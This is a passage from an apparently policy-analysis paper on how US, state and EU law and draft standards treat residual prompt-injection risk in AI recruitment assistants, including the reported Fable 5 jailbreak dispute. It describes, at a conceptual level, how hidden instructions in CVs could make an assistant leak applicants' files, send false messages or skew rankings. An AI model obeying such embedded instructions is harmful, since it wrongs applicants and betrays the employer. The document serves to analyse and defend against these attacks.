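Federal policy on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, has moved faster than NIST's guidance. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had called off an earlier signing in May with about three hours' notice. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The draft would have given the government and its partners up to 90 days with a model before release.

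The signed order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for coverage, using classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal policy site, points out that a mandatory scheme would need authority from an existing statute or a new one.

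The threshold measures how well a model can hack, which has little to do with how easily someone can manipulate it. The employer's assistant could run on a modest model that falls far below the threshold but obeys every instruction in every CV. The order also gives no test of whether a model above the threshold is safe enough to release.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only the participating companies can see the details. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

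### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much stronger step and sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive, received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals, including any among Anthropic's own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

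The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

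Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that officials verbally described a possible jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic says other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and outsiders cannot check its account against the government's evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because there had been no formal testing and there was no agreed threshold.

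If officials required that no jailbreak succeed, probably no leading model could have passed. The Washington national security think tank CNAS (2026) notes that in April the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That model was still available when the government acted against Anthropic. Officials may instead have thought that the Fable jailbreak gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere. That would be a more sensible test, but it requires a comparison with other models, and the government has published none.

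Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, arguing that companies and governments have no agreed way to describe it. According to SecurityBrief UK, an assessor adds up four scores, including one for how much skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a practical attack and one for how easily people could discover it. The total puts the jailbreak in a band from informational to critical, and the assessor can move it to a higher band if the total understates the danger. The scale would make disputes like the one in June easier to follow, but someone would still have to decide which band justifies withdrawing a model.

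On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that such steps amount to licensing without a licensing law. The Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but its description fits what happened, because OpenAI held back a product until officials agreed to the launch. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Because the threshold is secret, other companies cannot plan around it, and a court cannot use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

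### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and to follow it. Companies began publishing policies on severe risks voluntarily in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025. SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

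SB 53 makes a company's own thresholds enforceable but lets the company choose them, so a developer that promises less can be held to less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The law also addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It could cover a jailbreak that helped someone build a biological weapon, but it would not cover a hijacked hiring assistant.

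New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law largely follows California's approach of publication and reporting. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

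The California rules most relevant to the employer come from the state's privacy agency. Since January 2026, they have required companies that handle large amounts of personal information to commission yearly cybersecurity audits. The first reports are due between April 2028 and April 2030, starting with the largest companies. The auditor must be independent but can come from inside the company, and examines measures such as access controls and security testing. The rules do not set a maximum success rate for attacks.

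The same regulations require a company to do a risk assessment before it uses personal information in certain ways, including letting software make hiring decisions with no real human involvement. The company has to weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy, and the stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the use if the risks are greater. This is a test of acceptable risk, although the company does the weighing itself. The rule on hiring decisions may not apply if the employer's recruiters properly review the assistant's rankings, but it is more likely to apply if they simply accept the top of the list.

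The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to list state laws that conflict with the administration's lighter approach and refer them to a task force, which could challenge them in court, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order mentions laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A challenger might try that argument against SB 53's publication duty. But only a court or Congress can override a state law, and the June 2026 order does not address the matter, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes.

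### How voluntary guidance becomes a duty

Companies may end up having to follow NIST's guidance even though no law requires it. Wallsten and Oh Lam write that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect", and they expect courts, government buyers and insurers to adopt whatever standard NIST publishes.

Procurement may be the quickest route. A federal agency that buys an AI assistant can write the relevant overlay into the contract, and the supplier has to comply or lose the sale. Once the supplier has built the controls, it has little reason to remove them from the version it sells to private employers. If enough suppliers do the same, the controls become an industry custom that courts can consider. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) also expects agent standards to influence supervisory actions, and advises financial institutions to get involved before that happens.

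Safe harbours reward compliance. If Ohio added the AI overlays to the frameworks that count towards its data-breach defence, companies could still ignore them but might lose the defence.

Expert witnesses can also bring guidance into a negligence case. An expert who cites a NIST document has a stronger argument than one who offers only an opinion. However, the employer could reply that NIST told organisations to adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they liked. An expert could use the document to show that careful employers restrict which files an assistant can open, but it would be much harder to use it to show that a filter that stopped 80% of attacks should have stopped 95%, because NIST has published no such figure.

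### The argument over a binding federal rule

Several bills in Congress would create federal duties. Tech Policy Press describes two of them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about reports of serious incidents. Conner also mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the problem. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

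The events of June are a strong argument for legislation. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the executive order created a workable structure and should have made it mandatory. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only if it had to disclose the restriction and a court could review it. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that if Congress doesn't write a considered rule now, it will write one in a panic after a disaster.

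The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government with control over a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including over what its models are allowed to say. That danger already exists, since companies currently have no published criteria to appeal to, and a statute with public criteria and judicial review would probably reduce it. Publishing every test could help developers prepare their models to pass, so Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a general measure of computing power or capability from which developers can tell whether the rules cover them.

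The practical objections are harder to answer. Review delays useful products, and Frazier and Rozenshtein question whether CAISI has enough staff to do it, since developers recently released six models within three months. Rules can also favour large companies. ACT, a trade association for app developers, told NIST that guidance written with the biggest companies in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think this is a major problem yet, because so many kinds of company are competing to supply parts of agent systems. They worry more that NIST will write one company's design, such as a method for identifying agents, into a standard that every competitor must then build around.

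Most of this debate concerns the release of frontier models. A licence for the model inside the hiring assistant would not settle which files the employer should let it open or what should happen to a CV with hidden text. Congress could require companies that use such systems to take specific measures, like limiting an assistant's access to files. Those requirements would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be secure, for the reasons the court gave in *LabMD*. A national cap on the attack success rate would be premature while CAISI is still asking how to assess the security of a single system.

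## What the EU AI Act requires and what it leaves to the provider

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, already includes a binding rule on residual risk. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell only if they manage the dangers. Article 9 requires the risk that remains in such a system to be acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit, and the company responsible for the system is the first to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

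The recruitment assistant is a high-risk system because Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do only a minor or preparatory task, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their CVs is profiling. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if the output of their AI is used in the EU. An employer in Chicago that ranks candidates for a job in Dublin would have to comply.

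Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the invented employer buys a finished assistant, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the employer commissions its own assistant, the employer is both. An employer can also become a provider unintentionally, because Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use. A personnel department that connects an ordinary chatbot to its inbox and asks it to rank candidates therefore takes on all of the provider's duties. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains in detail.

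### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published in the Official Journal nine days before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

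According to Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Without such standards, companies would have had to show that they met the Act's general requirements with no agreed way to do so.

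Systems already on the market get further relief. If a provider lawfully supplied at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This rule could discourage better protection against prompt attacks. Redesigning an assistant's access to files, or replacing its language model, may count as a significant design change and end the exemption. A provider might therefore delay an improvement while attackers continue to improve their methods.

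### Who judges the risk

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and adopt measures against them. It must also consider foreseeable misuse and what it learns after the system goes on sale. Hidden instructions in CVs clearly belong in this process, even though a recruiter whose assistant reads a hostile CV is using it as intended.

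Under Article 9, only harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights counts, whereas the Hand formula, as the Sedona Conference applies it, covers costs and benefits to everyone, including the company. The employer's embarrassment over a message sent in its name therefore does not count by itself under Article 9. A leak of applicants' files does, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A manipulated ranking is less clear, because nobody has a right to be interviewed. But the legislators put recruitment systems on the high-risk list because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods, so a provider that ignored manipulated rankings would take a considerable legal risk.

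The central rule is in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider's measures must be such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The wording does not specify who judges, but the Act elsewhere makes the provider responsible for ensuring that its system meets these requirements, so the provider has to judge first. It chooses the criterion, measures the risk and decides whether the system passes. It also earns money from each sale, while the applicants bear much of the risk.

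The provider has to judge whether the risk from each hazard is acceptable, and then whether the overall risk from the system is acceptable. A vendor might accept the risk of a leaked file and the risk of a manipulated ranking when it considers each separately, but it would still have to judge whether the combined risk to applicants is acceptable.

Paragraph 5 also sets the order of the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A vendor therefore cannot just warn recruiters to look out for hidden text if its software could check for it.

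Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Prompt injection has no complete fix, but that is a weak reason for a vendor to treat it as outside the article. Paragraph 3 covers risks that a provider can mitigate but not eliminate, and limits on file access plainly mitigate this one. Paragraph 5 also requires controls for "risks that cannot be eliminated", which would make little sense if the article excluded such risks.

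Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 9 does not specify the numbers. A vendor breaks this rule if it tests its assistant against hostile CVs and only then decides that a 10% attack success rate is good enough. If it had chosen 10% beforehand, it would have followed this part of the procedure, whether or not 10% is acceptable.

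### How far the provider has to go

"Technically feasible" is a demanding standard if cost is ignored. It would be technically feasible for a vendor to run every CV through ten different models and have two people check each result, even though few employers would buy such a product.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was even stricter and would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this phrase to EU medical device law, where it had already caused problems. Device law now defines the phrase as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the Commission left that definition out of its AI proposal.

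The Commission had also been strict about cost before. In 2010 it objected to a risk management standard for medical devices that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. ALARP requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Under the clarification that followed, manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks without considering economics at all.

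Manufacturers continued to weigh costs. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that the trade body for the firms that certify devices reported uncertainty about where risk reduction could stop, and that some consultants told manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, showing that a device had state-of-the-art protection became accepted as evidence that its maker had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the strict rule hid cost-benefit decisions and left technical standards and industry practice to determine where risk reduction stopped.

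They preferred a test of reasonableness like the one in negligence law, which counts both the cost of a precaution and how it affects the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives, for instance, but nobody proposes it because cars would be much less useful. Similarly, a hiring assistant that refused every CV with an unusual layout might be safer from attack but much less useful to employers and applicants.

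Fraser and Bello y Villarino take seriously the objection that reasonableness involves value judgements, and that a commercial provider has an interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. They propose giving safety more weight than cost, as ALARP does, and involving regulators and the people affected. They also point out that the strict rule requires value judgements too, since someone still has to decide when to stop reducing risk.

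The European Parliament proposed amendments in 2023 that went much of the way towards their position. The final Act adopted only some of them.

| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
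| Outside participation in design | None required | Experts and external stakeholders, when relevant | None required |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |

The final text also limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. This limit came from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Paragraph 4 adds that providers should minimise risks while achieving "an appropriate balance" in how they implement the requirements. These words give a provider some basis for considering cost. But the legislators left out a proposed explicit reasonableness test for residual risk and the duty to weigh measures against benefits. A provider that relies on Fraser and Bello y Villarino's argument therefore has less support in the final Act than in the Parliament's version.

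Scholars disagree about how to fill the gap. Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that important parts of the Act are not truly based on risk, partly because the Act does not weigh a system's risks against its benefits. On his reading, a vendor could not defend a vulnerable assistant by pointing out that it saves recruiters thousands of hours.

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the final text through ALARP and proportionality, the principle that a legal burden should not exceed what its purpose requires. He compares the Act's banned uses to ALARP's top band, where a risk is intolerable whatever the benefit, and its high-risk systems to the middle band, where a risk is tolerable only if the provider has reduced it until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the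 benefit. If nobody yet knows how to remove a risk, the provider can argue that it has met the standard, but the risk is no longer acceptable once other providers learn to remove it.

The choice of reading could decide what a vendor has to build. Suppose a second check on rankings would cost €30,000 a year and prevent harm to applicants worth €20,000 a year (both figures are invented). A plain cost-benefit test would not require the check. ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) probably would, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the check cost €2 million, only a literal reading of "technically feasible" would still require it.

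Teichmann's reading makes the article workable and still favours the people at risk. However, the Act mentions neither ALARP nor gross disproportion, and the Commission once rejected a similar reading for medical devices. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a vendor needs a better reason to reject a feasible control than that its cost slightly exceeds its benefit.

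"Acceptable" must also mean more than "technically feasible". Otherwise, any system would pass once its provider had taken every feasible measure, however dangerous it remained. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make this point about risk reduction in general, and it matters especially for prompt attacks, because some risk will remain after every available measure. A provider may have to conclude that it has done all it can and that the product still should not go on sale. The NCSC's advice that some systems may not suit a language model leads to the same conclusion.

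### Resilience against manipulation

The first paragraph of Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Paragraph 5 requires it to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV fits this description, because the employer has authorised the applicant to submit a CV but not to change how the assistant ranks candidates.

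A recruiter who jailbreaks the assistant fits less well, because the employer has authorised the recruiter to use it. The provider would still have to consider such jailbreaks under Article 9 as foreseeable misuse.

Paragraph 5 requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including manipulation of training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. A provider therefore cannot rely on prevention alone if it could also detect a successful attack and limit the damage. The paragraph does not name prompt injection, but a hostile CV is an input designed to cause a mistake.

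The Act also leaves open how strong these measures must be, requiring that technical solutions be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The same filter might be appropriate in an assistant that only summarises CVs for a recruiter but inadequate in one that can open files and send messages. The wording allows for that difference, but it does not specify whether a filter that stops 95% of attacks is good enough for either. Legal scholarship offers limited help. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, observed that earlier work on the Act had paid little attention to these provisions and identified legal shortcomings in them.

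The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, appears to set a much stricter rule. It covers software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU, and its main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must put products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. Prompt injection is a known vulnerability that nobody can patch out of a language model, so a literal reading would keep every product that contains a language model off the market.

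The legislators cannot have intended that, because the Cyber Resilience Act has an article that allows high-risk AI systems meeting its requirements to also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A more workable reading is that the law means vulnerabilities in the particular product. If a hostile CV can make the assistant send one applicant's file to another, the product has a known exploitable vulnerability, which the vendor can remove by restricting access to files.

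The manipulated ranking is harder to fit into this reading, because a skilful applicant can exploit it in ordinary use and the vendor has no patch for it. The vendor would have to rely on the law's introductory words, which tie the ban to the manufacturer's own assessment of cybersecurity risk. This again raises the question of how much risk is acceptable. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to an assistant that the employer builds only for itself, and it only partly covers cloud services.

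### Two draft standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to turn the AI Act's general duties into technical standards. In May 2026 they sent two relevant drafts to their members, the national standards bodies, for enquiry, the stage at which members comment and propose changes. Both drafts carry a warning that they may change and should not be referred to as European Standards. A draft can give a provider a presumption of conformity only after it completes the rest of that process and the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal.

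Under CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, prEN 18228 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), the provider reduces the risks and evaluates whether those that remain are acceptable. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must support the criteria with evidence and take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as currently and generally accepted good practice. This need not include research that is still experimental.

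This approach would improve on an unexplained decision because a vendor would have to write down its criterion, and an inspector could later compare the test results with it. But two vendors of similar assistants could accept attack success rates of 1% and 20%, and the draft contains no figure that would show which was wrong.

The reference to the state of the art may narrow that range. If most vendors of hiring software kept successful attacks below 2%, a vendor that accepted 20% would struggle to call its practice generally accepted. But this judges safety by what the industry usually does. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand held that a whole trade had lagged behind. A European authority could reach a similar result by finding the residual risk unacceptable under the Act itself, but the draft's definition would not help it much. The Commission's earlier request for standards contained a similar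 definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found it vague to the point of circularity, because it was unclear whether standards were meant to follow the state of the art or determine it.

The second draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity. Unlike the Act, it names prompt injection and defines its direct and indirect forms. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) accepts that providers cannot fully eliminate cybersecurity risks specific to AI, and it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It aims for a level of resilience appropriate to the system's purpose and conditions of use.

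It also gives providers some freedom in choosing their defences. Where a particular technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use other measures if it can justify them in its technical documentation. This suits prompt attacks fairly well, because a provider that cannot reliably detect hostile instructions could restrict the assistant's access to files instead. But the same provider decides which techniques are unattainable, picks the substitute and writes the justification, so a careless one could rule out a technique that was only inconvenient.

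The opening pages of both drafts are free, but the detailed clauses are in the versions that standards bodies sell. In the risk management draft, these include clause 4.4, on criteria for acceptable risk, and clause 9.3, on evaluating residual risk. In the cybersecurity draft, they include clause 9.3, on accepting risk, and clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria for tests. The free pages show that the risk management draft's scope rules out any fixed level of acceptable risk in clause 4.4. The cybersecurity draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate, but clause 11.9 shares a single page with four other headings, which leaves no room for detailed pass marks for different systems and attacks. The clause on threats to generative AI, which includes language models, is also only about a page long.

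The two drafts measure harm somewhat differently. The risk management draft concerns people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and CEN-CENELEC says it is not for managing risks that organisations face. The cybersecurity draft defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and a note to that definition refers to harm to an organisation. CEN-CENELEC intends the results of the security work to feed into the wider risk management process, which should cover harm to people. A vendor that did only the security work could protect its own systems but overlook harm to people, such as the applicant who lost an interview.

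### Who checks the provider's judgement

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some products, including many medical devices, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess them. Among the stand-alone systems in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need one.

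Hiring software goes through internal control instead. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to agree that the residual risk is acceptable before the system goes into use. This is true even if the provider does not follow the harmonised standards, although it then loses the presumption of conformity.

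The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. If the final version of prEN 18228 still contains no acceptable levels of risk, a provider that follows it could presume that it had used a proper process for setting its criterion, but would have a much weaker claim that the number it chose was right.

Public authorities can later review and overrule a provider's judgement. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which can demand a provider's documentation, test its system and order the provider to fix or withdraw it. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it can require action even when the system complies with the Act. Providers that break their duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.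 Data protection and product liability law may also apply after an attack.

An authority can act only after it notices a problem, and manipulated rankings are easy to miss. Someone who receives a leaked file may complain, but applicants pushed down a ranking will not know to do so. The provider's first judgement about this kind of harm may therefore never be reviewed.

### Applying the rules to the recruitment assistant

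A vendor preparing the assistant for the EU market would start by listing the ways a CV containing a prompt attack could harm applicants. The assistant might reveal someone's file, send an applicant a false message or rank people wrongly.

The file leak is the simplest case. Restricting the assistant to the file and address of the applicant under review is technically feasible and inexpensive. A vendor that omitted this measure would fail a literal test of feasibility, an ALARP test and probably a plain cost-benefit test, so the scholarly disagreement would not help the vendor.

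False messages need a further control, because text in a CV could still make the assistant tell the applicant that they have the job. The vendor could limit the assistant to a few approved messages and require a recruiter to confirm any offer or rejection.

For the ranking, the vendor can check each CV for hidden text and send any that contain it to a recruiter. Rejecting those CVs automatically would be risky, because Article 9 requires providers to consider the effects on vulnerable groups, and some hidden text is there for blind readers. The vendor must also test how often attacks get past the check and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

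Suppose each employer receives 50 CVs a year with instructions aimed at the assistant, which is within the earlier range of 40 to 95, and 2% of them succeed. Each employer would then have one manipulated ranking a year on average, and a vendor with 200 customers of that size would have 200 a year across the product. The success rate, the number of customers and the choice of 50 are invented, but the calculation shows why the vendor may see the risk differently from any one employer. Article 9 refers to the system's overall residual risk, which is a good reason for the vendor to count all 200 manipulated rankings.

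The vendor must also tell the employer what level of cybersecurity it tested and what circumstances could affect it. As a deployer, the employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor how it works and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. It does not have to judge under Article 9 whether the residual risk is acceptable. The Act requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, but an ordinary private employer is exempt because that duty mainly covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance.

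The employer knows things the vendor does not, such as how many people apply for each job, how closely recruiters check the list and how much a lost interview is likely to matter. A vendor could ask its customers for this information and set a stricter criterion for employers whose recruiters rarely look beyond the top ten names. Article 9 gives some support for this, since it requires providers to consider the context in which deployers will use the system and the training they can expect deployers to have.

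## Writing down how much risk is acceptable before testing

The EU's AI Act requires providers to set their test thresholds in advance but lets them choose the numbers, as does the draft standard prEN 18228. An acceptability criterion is a rule, written in advance, for how much residual risk is acceptable. A company can write this rule in several ways, and its choice determines what engineers must measure and how easily managers can explain away a bad result.

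### Why the criterion comes before the results

Suppose a vendor tests its hiring assistant against five kinds of hostile CV, and the attacks succeed 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 30% of the time (all invented figures). If the vendor has set no criterion, it can report the median, 3%, and call it acceptable. It can report the average, 8%, and argue that rival products do worse. It can also decide that the fifth kind of attack is unrealistic and leave it out. It can do any of these without lying, and all three look more reasonable than they would have a year earlier, because the company has now paid for the development and promised customers a launch date. If the vendor had written down before testing that no kind of attack may succeed more than 5% of the time, the assistant would have failed.

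A company that sets its limit after testing can decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this motivated reasoning in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and setting the limit in advance prevents it. They write about the most capable models, but the vendor of a hiring assistant has the same incentive. They also warn that a limit set in advance gives a company more reason to produce a low risk estimate. A vendor that cannot change its limit may test with weaker attacks instead.

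The criterion therefore needs to cover the pass mark and the test itself, including who plays the attacker and how long they get. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or splitting a risk into steps and asking different people to estimate each one. If a company later learns that it chose its criterion badly, it can change it, but it should keep the old version, write down the reason and get approval from someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.

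### A ceiling on harm

The most direct kind of criterion limits how often a harm may happen. The best-known examples come from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and go back to a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. According to HSE, the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

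HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the upper limit for a person's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Above those limits, HSE normally regards the risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The safety consultants Burnup and Smith write that industry widely uses the document to set its own boundaries.

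These limits are for deaths, so an employer cannot apply them to stolen CVs. Regulators disagree even about deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Each figure reflects a judgement about how much safety is worth, even though it looks technical.

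A ceiling on harm limits the thing people care about. It also lets engineers find the cheapest way to meet it and lets a company compare different dangers in the same units. But the risk is hard to estimate. American aviation rules can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, because engineers can test parts and study decades of flights. Prompt attacks have a much shorter record, and attackers change their methods.

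Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to let risk thresholds inform, but not determine, decisions about frontier models. They would use the thresholds mainly to set limits on a model's capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk. A company worried about prompt attacks could similarly decide how much harm is acceptable, then work out how low the attack success rate would have to be.

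### As low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP test (as low as reasonably practicable) applies to risks between HSE's upper and lower limits. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn HSE document for inspectors of major chemical sites, reduces the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator must show that the cost of a rejected measure was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would have reduced.

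HSE expresses this as the proportion factor, a ratio of cost to benefit. It assumes that an operator in the middle region must accept a factor of at least 1, and that the factor rises as the risk approaches the upper limit. HSE mentions a suggested maximum of 10 but says it is unclear how the factor should rise. Suppose a control would prevent harm worth £10,000 a year. An operator whose risk was already low could refuse to pay much more than that each year, while one close to the limit might have to pay up to £100,000. Above the limit, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

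HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates, so a company cannot use a low estimate to justify skipping a standard control. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. An assistant could have every affordable control and still leak a file each week, so HSE combines ALARP with a ceiling. A vendor that has not fixed its proportion factor in advance can also wait until it knows the price of a control it does not want, then choose a factor that justifies leaving it out.

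### Comparison with what the system replaces

A clerk who handles job applications can also be deceived, for example by a caller who pretends to be a manager and asks for a candidate's file. It would be odd to reject an assistant for leaking files if it leaked fewer than the clerk did. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators made a similar comparison in 1983, when they considered the risks of generating electricity from coal, the competing method.

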